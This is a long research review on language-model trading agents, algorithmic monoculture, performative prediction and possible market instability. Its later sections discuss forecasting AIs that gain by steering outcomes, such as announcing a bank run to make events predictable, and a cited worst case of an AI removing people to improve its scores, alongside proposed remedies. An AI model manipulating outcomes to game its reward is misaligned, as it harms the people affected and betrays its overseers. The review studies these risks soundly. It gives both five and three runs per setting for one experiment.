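The same researchers then built a market for one asset, in which language model agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. They ran each setting five times, for 100 rounds each time. The asset's fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through each run and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. Agents saw a slightly noisy signal of this value, and the price moved according to the difference between purchases and sales.

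With more language model traders, the average distance between price and fair value fell. When all the traders were language models, this tracking error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously on any given gap between price and fair value. Each market used only one model, so its agents were about as alike as possible, and their similarity helped because they were all following an accurate signal.

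In a further experiment, every agent received eight pieces of commentary each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the agents continued to track fair value well. In a second version, agents read in all eight pieces that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. In this second version, the price moved further from fair value as the number of language models increased. With no random traders left, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price towards fair value only 42% of the time, compared with 100% under the mixed commentary.

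The researchers present this as evidence that correlated reasoning becomes dangerous when shared information is wrong. The experiment shows that language model traders can spread a false claim into prices, but the size of the effect follows largely from the instruction. When the fair value is 120, an agent that believes the commentary will value the asset at 92 to 96 and sell above that price. Agents running on different models would have the same effect if they followed the same advice, so the experiment is stronger evidence about shared information than about similar models. Giving each agent different commentary, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic, would have helped to separate the two.

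The experiment ran each setting three times. It varied the proportion of language models but not the total number of traders, so it doesn't test the prediction that a shared error persists as that number grows. The fair value and the misleading commentary both came from outside the market. Participants in a learning-to-forecast experiment can create a bubble through their forecasts alone, but these agents had to be misled, so the result shows a danger to markets other than self-generated instability.

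The paper's appendix shows how much mixing models can help by dividing each agent's remainder into three parts: one common to its model family, one common to all agents because they see the same information or face the same limits, and one of its own. Suppose these have variances of 30, 20 and 50. In a very large crowd from a single family, the variance of the average remainder has a floor of 50. Splitting the crowd evenly between two unrelated families lowers the floor to 35, and six families lower it to 25. No number of families can bring it below 20, because all agents share that part of the remainder.

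### The monoculture argument

Concern about everyone using the same algorithm predates language models. The usual comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. By that analogy, a shared algorithm does well in normal times and fails badly after an unexpected shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock.

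In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm must hire the next person on the same list. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would have an independent assessment of those who remain. Under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though the two would hire better people on average if both ranked candidates themselves.

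The result doesn't carry over directly to asset prices, because a firm choosing second benefits from an independent opinion, while a forecaster in a positive-feedback market earns more by agreeing with the others. In both cases, though, each participant's best choice can leave the group worse off.

Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and compared several ways for firms to choose models. Firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from one of several companies. These models made more similar mistakes than a random selection would, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Having every firm use the same randomly chosen model gave the worst results of any arrangement with language models. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in a related hiring model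 and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk in that setting.

Similar analysis can make prices reveal less private information even when the analysis is correct. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) considers investors who combine public records with private discoveries. Suppose an investor learns from a supplier that a company has received unusually large orders. If the investor's AI has already predicted strong sales from public reports, the discovery changes the forecast less, so the investor trades less on it and the price reveals less of it. In one numerical example, the precision with which prices revealed private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when investors first adopted more advanced AI.

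Investors with weaker tools gained in Shimao's model because they could now infer from prices what better-equipped traders had worked out from the public records. Shimao also gave two OpenAI models the same company data and hypothetical private estimate of earnings. The newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than GPT-5.2 did. A market full of such agents might look calm and well informed even though its prices leave out facts that nobody has published.

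### When variety steadies a market

A monoculture is risky when its agents make errors, because similarity multiplies those errors in the risk floor, ρσ². Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash behaved identically, but they made no errors when they were the only agents in the market, and they held the price at 60. Copies of Qwen3-14B shared a habit of extrapolating, and their markets always formed bubbles. A mixture of six models fell between the two, with bubbles in about half its runs.

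The mixed market is harder to explain with the formula, because the formula treats each agent's errors as given. In a market with expectations feedback, agents see the prices their forecasts produce and change their forecasts in response. Six independent forecasters with errors of equal size would share about 17% of their squared error, because six errors are too few to cancel fully. In the mixed market of Saxena and colleagues, the shared part was 41%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Some of the correlation came from price moves that surprised all the agents at once, but some probably came from different models following the same trend.

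The price depends only on the average forecast, so varied strategies steady the market only if they lower the average response to a trend. Fundamentalists lower that response as long as they keep forecasting 60.

| Agents in the market | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that all forecast 60 | Price stays at 60 | Observed with Gemini-3-Flash |
| Copies that all extrapolate | Bubbles | Observed with Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think |
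| Copies that see an accurate fair value | Price tracks it | Observed with three models |
| Copies told that the fair value is too high | Price moves far from it | Observed with three models, three runs per setting |
| Six different models, free to change strategy | Bubbles in 52% of runs | Observed for one mixture |
| Two straight-line trend followers and four agents that never leave 60 | Disturbances die out | Calculated, not tested with language models |

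The experiments show that identical agents can be steady or unstable, depending on what they share. The price formula and the way Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stopped forecasting 60 suggest that variety helps only when enough agents refuse to follow the trend, but this is an inference. Nobody appears to have run the mixed market with some agents prevented from adapting.

Adaptation also makes similarity hard to measure in advance. A test in a calm market would class GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-14B as different, but both extrapolate once a bubble is under way. Qiu and Han predicted that agents that seem diverse in normal times would act alike under stress, as these two did. However, the models probably converged because they were responding to the same price, whether or not their internal representations were similar.

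## Predictors retrained on outcomes they helped to cause

GPT-5 Mini began extrapolating partway through a market, after reading prices that its own forecasts had helped to set. A company that regularly refits a forecasting model to recent data creates a slower version of this loop, because people's reactions to the model's earlier forecasts shaped some of that data. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions performative because they change the distribution of the outcomes they predict.

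### Retraining as a loop

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default, and then refits its model to those defaults.

In their theory, using a model with parameters θ produces data with a distribution D(θ), and a loss function, such as squared error, measures how badly a model fits each data point. Retraining means

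new θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model, when used, would have a lower average loss on the data that model's use would produce. In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that a company can check stability with the data it already has, but to check optimality it would need to know how people would have reacted to models it never used.

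When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast that matches the true probability may not have the lowest expected error. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × (announced probability − 0.5). Announcing 75% is stable, because the true probability is then 75%, and the expected squared error is 0.1875. Announcing 83.3% raises the true probability to only 76.7%, so the forecast is wrong, but the expected squared error falls to 0.1833. The error falls because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin easier to predict, and this reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

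### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three constants. The last column gives the values of these constants in the one-period forecasting market, where the model is a single number (the forecast everybody uses) and the loss is squared error.

| Constant | What it measures | Value in the market |
|---|---|---|
| ε, sensitivity | How far the outcomes can shift when the parameters change by one unit | the size of b |
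| β, smoothness | How much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit | 2 |
| γ, strong convexity | How sharply, at the least, the loss curves upwards around its lowest point | 2 |

Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions does not hold.

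In the market, the theorem requires b to lie between −1 and 1, and a direct calculation gives the same range. If everyone keeps each forecast until the random shocks average out and then replaces it with the average price, full retraining works like naive forecasting. Each retraining multiplies the forecast's deviation from the fundamental price of 60 by b. With b at 0.952, a group that starts at 90 needs about 70 retrainings to get within 1 of that price.

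The theorem depends only on the size of b, so it gives the same result for both Amsterdam markets, although people behaved very differently in them. It also does not cover what a forecaster earns on the way to the stable point.

### Smaller steps

Under strong negative feedback, retraining can converge if it moves the forecast only part of the way to the newly fitted value, as adaptive forecasters do. With b = −1.5, full retraining diverges, but moving halfway each time multiplies the forecast's deviation from 60 by 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25, so three retrainings bring a forecast of 90 to within half a euro of 60.

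With b above 1, neither method works, and smaller steps only slow the departure from 60.

Perdomo and colleagues' second theorem covers partial retraining, in which the model takes one gradient step on the loss instead of minimizing it fully. When each step moves the forecast halfway to the minimum, the theorem guarantees convergence only if the absolute value of b is below about 0.29. The market with b = −1.5 is far outside that range and still converges, so a market can be stable without meeting the theorem's condition.

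### Many predictors

Suppose six models each supply a sixth of the average forecast in the market with b = −1.5. If one model retrains while the others keep forecasting 60, each retraining shrinks its deviation from 60 by three-quarters and reverses its sign. If all six retrain at once, their shared deviation grows by half each time. Retraining them in turn, one per period, makes the price settle again, because only a sixth of the average forecast changes at a time. A developer that updates every copy of a model on the same day removes this stabilizing effect.

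Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove a more dramatic result for predictors that learn from the same outcome. In their model,

outcome = part the predictors cannot affect − sum of (influence × prediction) + noise

where each predictor has its own influence. A prediction is a weighted average of several features of the data, such as economic indicators, and the predictor learns the weights. After each round, it shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its error, at a speed set by a learning rate.

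With small enough learning rates, the predictors converge to a stable point, which is also optimal in this model. But for any fixed learning rate, there is a level of total influence above which the system is chaotic. Formally, this means there are uncountably many starting points such that any two of the resulting paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again.

One of their simulations has two features, and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. Near that point, each round multiplies a small deviation by

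1 − 4.2 × learning rate × (1 + total influence).

With a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, the factor is −2.15, so the weight overshoots further each time and the simulation is chaotic. With a learning rate of 0.03, the factor would be −0.89 and small deviations would die out. The weights overshoot in the same way as the market with b = −1.5, but they have to stay between 0 and 1, so they jump around irregularly instead of growing without limit.

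Piliouras and Yu motivate their model with hedge funds whose trades move prices, and suggest that too many funds could make a market unpredictable. The example fits their equation poorly, because the equation describes negative feedback, whereas funds that buy because they expect higher prices create positive feedback. Adding predictors also raises total influence in their model, but in the laboratory markets the price depends on the average forecast, so a hundred forecasters have the same total influence as six. The proof of chaos still applies to a single-model market with strong negative feedback, because it assumes that all the predictors start from the same model.

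### What the 2026 results guarantee

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to strong feedback, and each changes what counts as success.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study algorithms that update a model after every observation. Such an algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss ends up no higher than that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight for the same data. They prove that any such algorithm leads to a performatively stable mixture, however strongly or abruptly outcomes react to the model. The mixture is a random draw from all the models used so far, and its stability means that

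average loss of the models used ≤ average loss of any one fixed model on the same data + regret/T

where T is the number of rounds and regret/T shrinks towards zero. The guarantee covers the whole sequence, so the latest model may still be changing. It also judges the alternative model on data that this model would not have produced.

Allowing mixtures matters when no single stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half, and 1 otherwise. A forecaster that retrains on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. One that forecasts the average of all past outcomes stays close to one half, which is the optimal forecast. Even when a single stable model exists, finding it can be computationally infeasible if the models are complicated.

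In the positive-feedback market, however, this kind of stability can coexist with a badly wrong price. Suppose there are no random shocks, and everyone starts at 90 and then forecasts the average of all past prices. After 50 periods the forecast is still 84.2, and it would take more than a million periods to get halfway from 90 to 60. Yet the average squared error over the first 50 periods is about 1.5, so no fixed forecast could have beaten the group by more than that, and the sequence is already nearly stable by the definition.

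The guarantee also holds for b above 1, provided that forecasts have limits. With b = 1.1 and a limit of 100, a group that forecasts 100 produces a price of 104, and 100 is the closest forecast it can make. That forecast is performatively stable, even though the price has gone as high as the limit allows. A price can therefore run away without giving anyone a lasting reason to switch to another fixed model. The guarantee rules out only such a reason, although Farina and Perdomo present their result as an explanation of why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops.

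Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on the model. The quality of a video is an example, since the time people spend watching depends partly on quality and partly on how prominently a website displays the video. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. The price formula has the same form:

price = 60 × (1 − b) + b × average forecast.

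With b at 0.952, the stable signal is only 2.86, but it determines where the market can settle. Hardt adds a penalty δ for large predictions, which changes retraining to

new forecast = [60 × (1 − b) + b × old forecast] / (1 + δ).

This converges whenever the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. Retraining then recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its level. Direction is enough for a website that ranks thousands of videos, because it preserves their order by quality. In the market, a penalty of 0.1 makes forecasts converge to 19.4 instead of 60. At b = 1.1, the stable signal is −6, and a penalty of 0.2 takes the forecast to −60.

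Hardt also shows how to recover the level. Without shocks or a penalty, the first three forecasts under full retraining from 90 are 90, 88.57 and 87.21. The second change is 0.952 times the first, which gives b, and the forecaster can then calculate the level, 60, from b and any two successive forecasts. Shocks of half a euro would spoil this unless each forecast stayed in use long enough for them to average out. The forecaster would also have to know the average forecast and that the formula was linear.

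### Where the theory and the experiments part

The language models in the forecasting experiments adapted without retraining, because each period's prompt gave them a longer price record. The condition that b lies between −1 and 1 applies to successive rounds of retraining, so we cannot use it to predict whether prices will settle within one market.

In the basic theory, the same model always produces the same distribution of outcomes, whatever happened before. But a trend follower's forecast depends on the last two prices, so the same rule can produce a price of 60 or 900 depending on the recent past. Trend followers with a high extrapolation strength of 1.3 make prices swing ever more widely, even though b is only 0.952.

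The two time scales fit together if the thing being retrained is the whole forecasting rule. Let everyone use

forecast = 60 + c × (last price − 60) + g × latest price change.

Substituting this into the price formula gives prices that follow the same rule, with c and g each multiplied by b. A model refitted to the price records of its own copies would therefore adopt bc and bg, so each retraining would weaken the habit by about 5%. Starting with c = 1 and g = 1.3, the first five markets would be unstable and the sixth would settle. This result holds for the one-period market with plenty of data. Whether training a language model on market records would have a similar effect is unknown.

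Some versions of the theory include memory. In an early version described by Farina and Perdomo, each period's distribution blends the previous distribution with the one the current model would produce alone. This smooths changes, unlike trend following, which overshoots. Farina and Perdomo themselves allow outcomes to depend on past models in any way, and prove that a no-regret algorithm still does about as well as the best fixed model in hindsight. No experiment has yet shown that language models reading a price record behave like no-regret algorithms.

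Future language models may also train on data that earlier ones influenced. Hardt calculates that if a share λ of each round's training text comes from the previous model and the rest is real, the model's error shrinks to λ times its previous value each round. This result requires some data that the model did not affect, and market prices no longer meet that condition once models help to set them.

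### Forecasts that confirm themselves

A retrained model takes the latest data as given, whereas a more sophisticated forecaster would account for its own forecast's effect on the price. If one model supplies a share s of all forecasts and the others do not react, raising its forecast by one unit changes the price by s × b. In the positive-feedback market, this effect is 0.16 for one participant in six and 0.95 for a model that everybody uses.

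Economists once doubted that public forecasting was possible. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast changes what people do and so makes the forecast wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for prices, and Herbert Simon showed for elections, that a public forecast can still come true.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give their argument for a quantity between 0 and 1. Let R(y) be the outcome that a forecast y causes. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the difference R(y) − y is zero or higher at y = 0 and zero or lower at y = 1. If R has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some y from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. The argument does not show how to find this forecast, or that there is only one.

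Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a case with three. A newspaper's AI announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and worried readers withdraw their money. The true probability becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

If the newspaper announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the resulting probability matches the forecast. If it kept replacing its forecast with the probability it had just caused, the forecast would move away from 60% and end at 10% or 90%, depending on which side of 60% it started. The newspaper could honestly announce any of the three, but depositors would much prefer 10%.

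### Why rewarding accuracy can favour a predictable world

Suppose the newspaper pays its AI for a low expected squared error, and the AI knows the formula.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Among the honest forecasts, the payment is the same for a probable run as for a probable escape. The most profitable forecast of all is to announce a certain run, which is both dishonest and bad for the bank. If p is the announced probability and q the true one,

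expected squared error = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. A forecaster with no influence over the event can reduce only the second term, but one with influence can let the second rise slightly in order to reduce the first by more.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which forecasters do best by reporting honestly. This property depends on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who stated it explicitly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation without this assumption, and constructed a simple class of rules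 that avoids the problem in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts can influence outcomes, under fairly mild conditions, the best-paid forecast is almost never an honest one, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can keep the dishonesty as small as one likes, but the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. Such a rule might pay millions for accuracy near two-thirds and cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the dishonesty that small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-paid forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

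A forecaster has no such incentive in the laboratory price markets, because the random shocks are equally large at every price. A forecast of 60 is both stable and optimal in those markets. If the shocks instead had a standard deviation of 5% of the expected price, low prices would be easier to predict. For that case, the table shows the forecast with the lowest expected squared error for models with different shares of the positive-feedback market, if everyone else forecasts 60.

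| Share of forecasts | Best-paid forecast | Expected price |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 59.97 | 59.99 |
| Half | 59.74 | 59.88 |
| Nine tenths | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| All | 28.5 | 30.0 |

A model with the whole market would halve the price, which would also halve the expected squared error, from 9 to 4.5. A model with half the market would lower the price very little. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues find that a prediction market made up of small traders ends close to an honest forecast.

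A forecaster's small share of the market protects the market less well in two situations. First, each copy of a model might reason that the other copies will answer as it does, and then choose as if it had the whole market. Second, a patient forecaster gains influence over time. If the other five participants are naive, one who holds to the same forecast eventually moves the price 77% of the way to that forecast, compared with 16% in the first period. Gemini-3-Flash already predicted what other agents would forecast, but the experiments do not show whether it considered its own effect on them.

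### Removing the incentive

These questions matter in AI safety because some researchers hope to use powerful AI systems only as predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that large language models may be well described as predictive models of the world, and that using them carefully as predictors could be the safest known way to get advanced work from AI. The paper assumes that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never sacrifices the accuracy of one to make later ones easier. Such a predictor would not try to change the world to improve its future scores.

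Myopia would rule out the patient forecaster, but it would not be enough in the bank example, where a single forecast affects the event it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) cites Hubinger and colleagues for the worst case, in which an AI rewarded for accuracy gets rid of people to make the world more predictable.

Ordinary training may not create this incentive, because it adjusts a model to fit data that already exist and does not reward it for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures, including repeated retraining, lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Which honest forecast they reach depends on where they start, as with the newspaper that ends at 10% or 90%. Hudson lists ways the incentive could still arise. For example, a model might learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or competition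 might favour models whose forecasts happen to steer events. Investment firms that keep only their most accurate models would apply that kind of selection.

One proposed remedy is to have the AI forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an earlier design in which a mechanism occasionally hides the AI's answer from users, and the AI always aims to be right about those occasions. This removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but the forecasts can be badly wrong when people do read them. That is an advantage for warnings, since a good warning prevents what it predicts, but it would be a drawback for anyone who wanted to know tomorrow's price in a market that followed the forecasts.

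Hudson's own remedy starts from forecasts of what would happen under each action a decision-maker might take. Such forecasts give the forecaster a new incentive to lie. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it forecasts honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

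Hudson has two or more forecasters compete, and rewards each with its score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome raises every forecaster's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering towards it, but one can still gain by being more honest than a rival. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best action. In small experiments, training on this objective also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

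The proof assumes that each forecaster treats its rivals' forecasts as fixed. Copies of one model that always agreed would score zero whatever they forecast, so the competition would give them no reason to be honest. The method probably needs forecasters that can disagree.

Calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, can still be poor. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who can choose at random among forecasts can always efficiently find calibrated ones, even when outcomes react to them abruptly. But Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes and may have the largest expected error of any available forecast.

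In the simplest case, a bank's chance of a run always equals the announced chance, so every announcement is calibrated. Announcing 50% leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible, with an expected squared error of 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% reduces the error to zero. Perdomo regards steering the outcome in this way as a means of performing better that the older calibration standard ignores, whereas the safety researchers treat it as the danger. Both views have some force here, because a forecaster paid for accuracy would gain by steering and would earn the same whether it saved the bank or ruined it.

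## Does the laboratory evidence show a risk to real markets?

Six agents set the whole price in the laboratory, whereas millions of investors share that influence in a real stock market. This difference is one of several reasons why a laboratory bubble might not carry over. The argument that AI agents could destabilise a real market without any outside shock has five premises, and all of them must hold in the same market at the same time:

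1. AI agents carry enough weight to move prices.
2. The market has strong positive feedback.
3. The agents extrapolate price trends, or learn to.
4. Their errors line up.
5. Nothing corrects the price in time.

### How much AI agents trade

Many more people take financial advice from AI than let it place orders. The 56% of British adults in the 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey had used AI to help manage their money, which could just mean asking a chatbot about a household budget. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes two other uses short of autonomous trading. Charles Schwab, an American brokerage, gives ordinary investors AI-generated guidance, and JPMorgan has tested investing agents in a simulation.

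The figures for firms are just as broad. In *Engaging with the machine*, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, reported that 75% of the nearly 120 British financial firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024 already used some form of AI. A later survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in a news report on Euronext's website, found that 52% of finance firms used agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that trading firms use such systems mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, and not for fully autonomous trading.

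Some agents do place orders. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe* that Robinhood, an American brokerage for small investors, opened its accounts to AI agents less than a month before 23 June 2026. By September, Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts, according to Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. Lopez Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade*, mentions a portfolio of 50 million, presumably dollars, that follows GPT-based strategies.

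These amounts are too small to move a whole stock market. If each Robinhood agent controlled $10,000, together they would control $1.5 billion, while American shares are worth tens of trillions. Poor results may also slow adoption. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models that trade, describes a public contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most of them lost money. Gong (2026), in the conceptual paper *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects AI agents to work mainly as supervised assistants in the near future. This is a judgement, but it fits the Bank of England's account of what trading firms do.

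Agents could still matter in the shares of a small company, where $1.5 billion would be a large sum. They could also destabilize a market with a smaller share of the average forecast if other investors already follow trends. In the laboratory asset market, the price becomes unstable when the average extrapolation strength, g, exceeds 1.05. The table shows how much of the average forecast must come from agents that extend a straight line (g = 2) to push the market past that limit.

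| Average g of everyone else | Share of the forecast the agents need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1.0 | 5% |

Investors who act on AI advice add to this share even if they place every order themselves. No official source appears to publish the share of trading that AI agents account for, so nobody can say which row a real market is closest to. The premise is probably false for large markets in late 2026, but it could become true quickly. Robinhood's agents went from none to more than 150,000 accounts within about four months, and the Bank of England says firms may begin to rely on AI more directly if it starts to outperform their older models.

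### How strong the feedback is

In the standard asset-pricing formula, feedback strength depends on how much interest a buyer gives up before reselling. The laboratory's interest rate of 5% per period gives a strength of 0.952. In a real market, 5% would be a high rate for a whole year, and someone who plans to resell tomorrow gives up only about 0.02%. Feedback among such traders would have a strength of about 0.9998, closer to 1 than in the laboratory. Hommes reports estimates for the S&P 500 share index that are also close to 1, and briefly above it during the dot-com boom.

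However, the formula assumes that everyone buys in order to resell soon. A pension fund holding a share for decades cares more about dividends, and the experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that even a modest proportion of long-horizon forecasters can stabilize a market. Companies can also issue new shares when the price is high, much as builders put up more houses. Traders' forecasts don't automatically move prices, and the high prices that the GPT-3.5 agents expected in Henning and colleagues' market never occurred.

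Most of these restraints take time to work. A company needs days or weeks to issue shares, and a pension fund that reviews its holdings every quarter will not react to an afternoon's price rise. The same market can therefore have feedback close to 1 over an hour and much weaker feedback over five years. This makes the premise plausible for assets that people buy for resale, especially over short periods, but it is wrong for markets such as those for farm crops, where higher expected prices bring more supply.

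### Whether agents would follow trends

The forecasting experiments support this premise most directly. Five of the fifteen models formed bubbles when they traded only with copies of themselves, and two models that had forecast 60 began to extrapolate once others did. Ren and colleagues describe a larger simulation of up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimistic beliefs spread until they produced self-fulfilling bubbles.

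By contrast, a survey by Ren and colleagues reports that in a test on real prices, covering 20 years and more than 100 shares, language model strategies were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. Such agents would buy too little to feed a boom and might steady prices in a slump. Another study in the survey found that most models tend to bet against the prevailing opinion. In the experiment by Hansen and Lee, agents never copied the crowd unless their instructions explained when copying would be profitable.

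An agent tested on past prices cannot change them, so the test can't show whether it would learn to follow an upward trend created by its own trades or those of similar agents. Owners can also change how an agent trades with a few sentences of instructions, and they have a strong incentive to ask for whatever strategy has recently made money.

Some agents would therefore probably extrapolate in a market that was already trending, but the evidence that ordinary agents would start such a trend is weaker.

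### Whether their errors line up

Language models from different developers make similar mistakes on exam questions and in prediction markets, and Wang and Saxena found similar agreement in trading decisions. They gave three recent models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a position in a share and then showed them a fake headline. All three sold the whole position, as they did when shown the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Ren and colleagues also report a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a document, even a false one.

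The false information in these tests came from outside the market, so the tests don't show self-generated instability. However, they show that agents reading the same information may make the same decision even when their models come from different developers. Every agent can also see a falling price, so that could lead them to the same decision too.

Agents in real markets will differ more than agents in an experiment because their owners have different goals, holdings and time horizons. The models are also fairly inconsistent. According to Ren and colleagues, leading models made the same decision on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time, depending on the model and task, and models in a live trading benchmark each had a distinct and stable style.

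Variety in agents' styles gives only limited help because it does not remove the error that agents share. Two agents with different styles can also both sell when prices drop sharply.

Market data could settle how much agents trade alike. Economists already have a measure of herding, which Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny devised for fund managers:

herding = |share of traders buying − usual share| − average gap expected by chance

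Suppose 100 agents trade a certain share on a day when half of all trades across the market are purchases. If the agents decided independently, the proportion buying would typically differ from 50% by about 4 percentage points. If 70 of them buy, the difference is 20 points, and subtracting the 4 expected by chance gives a herding measure of 16. A high figure would show that the agents tended to trade in the same direction, but not that they had copied one another, because they might all have reacted to the same news.

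In November 2026, Ren and colleagues reported that none of the studies they reviewed had applied this measure, or the correlation between agents' positions, to live agent trading. The calculation is easy, but it requires knowing which orders came from AI agents, and no single firm's records cover the whole market. Until someone collects those data, the evidence for the premise comes from tests and simulations.

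### What might correct the price

Whether a correction comes in time depends on how fast the bubble grows, but a laboratory period doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of real time. Bubbles among copies of Qwen3-14B took about seven periods to peak. If a period lasted one second, only other trading programs and automatic trading halts could respond in time. Investors would have about seven months to notice that a share was overpriced if each period lasted a month, and the company would have time to issue more shares.

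In the forecasting experiments, nobody could sell an overpriced asset. In a real market, arbitrageurs can buy what is cheap and sell what is expensive, and short sellers can borrow a share and sell it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. Such trading is the best reason to doubt that laboratory bubbles would last in real markets. The market for British government bonds, or gilts, shows that it can work on a large scale. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds sold large amounts of gilts in the spring of 2026, after a conflict began in the Middle East. The sales amplified some price moves, but the market kept working because asset managers, insurers and pension funds were willing to buy.

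The same market had broken down in autumn 2022, when pension funds and insurers were the sellers. Their sales before the Bank stepped in were about half as large as those of the hedge funds in 2026, but they came within a single week instead of a month. The weekly pace was about twice as fast, and more than three times as fast when sales are weighted by how much the bonds' value responds to interest rates. Neither episode had much to do with AI, but together they suggest that buyers can absorb heavy selling if it is slow enough, and AI agents that react to the same signal could sell within minutes.

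Short sellers can also lose money while the price is still rising, even if they are right about the asset's value. In the earlier example of straight-line forecasts, the price rose from 83.6 to about 535 in five periods. Someone who had sold one borrowed share at 83.6 would by then have lost about 451, more than five times the sale price, and the lender would have demanded cash to cover the loss. If enough short sellers acted early, they could stop the rise, but any one of them might do better by waiting, or even by buying first, as the speculators do in De Long and colleagues' model.

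Human traders do not reliably correct prices either. Five of the six student groups in the 2008 experiment formed bubbles. The buyers who steadied the gilt market in 2026 bought because they wanted bonds at those prices, not because they expected the latest trend to continue.

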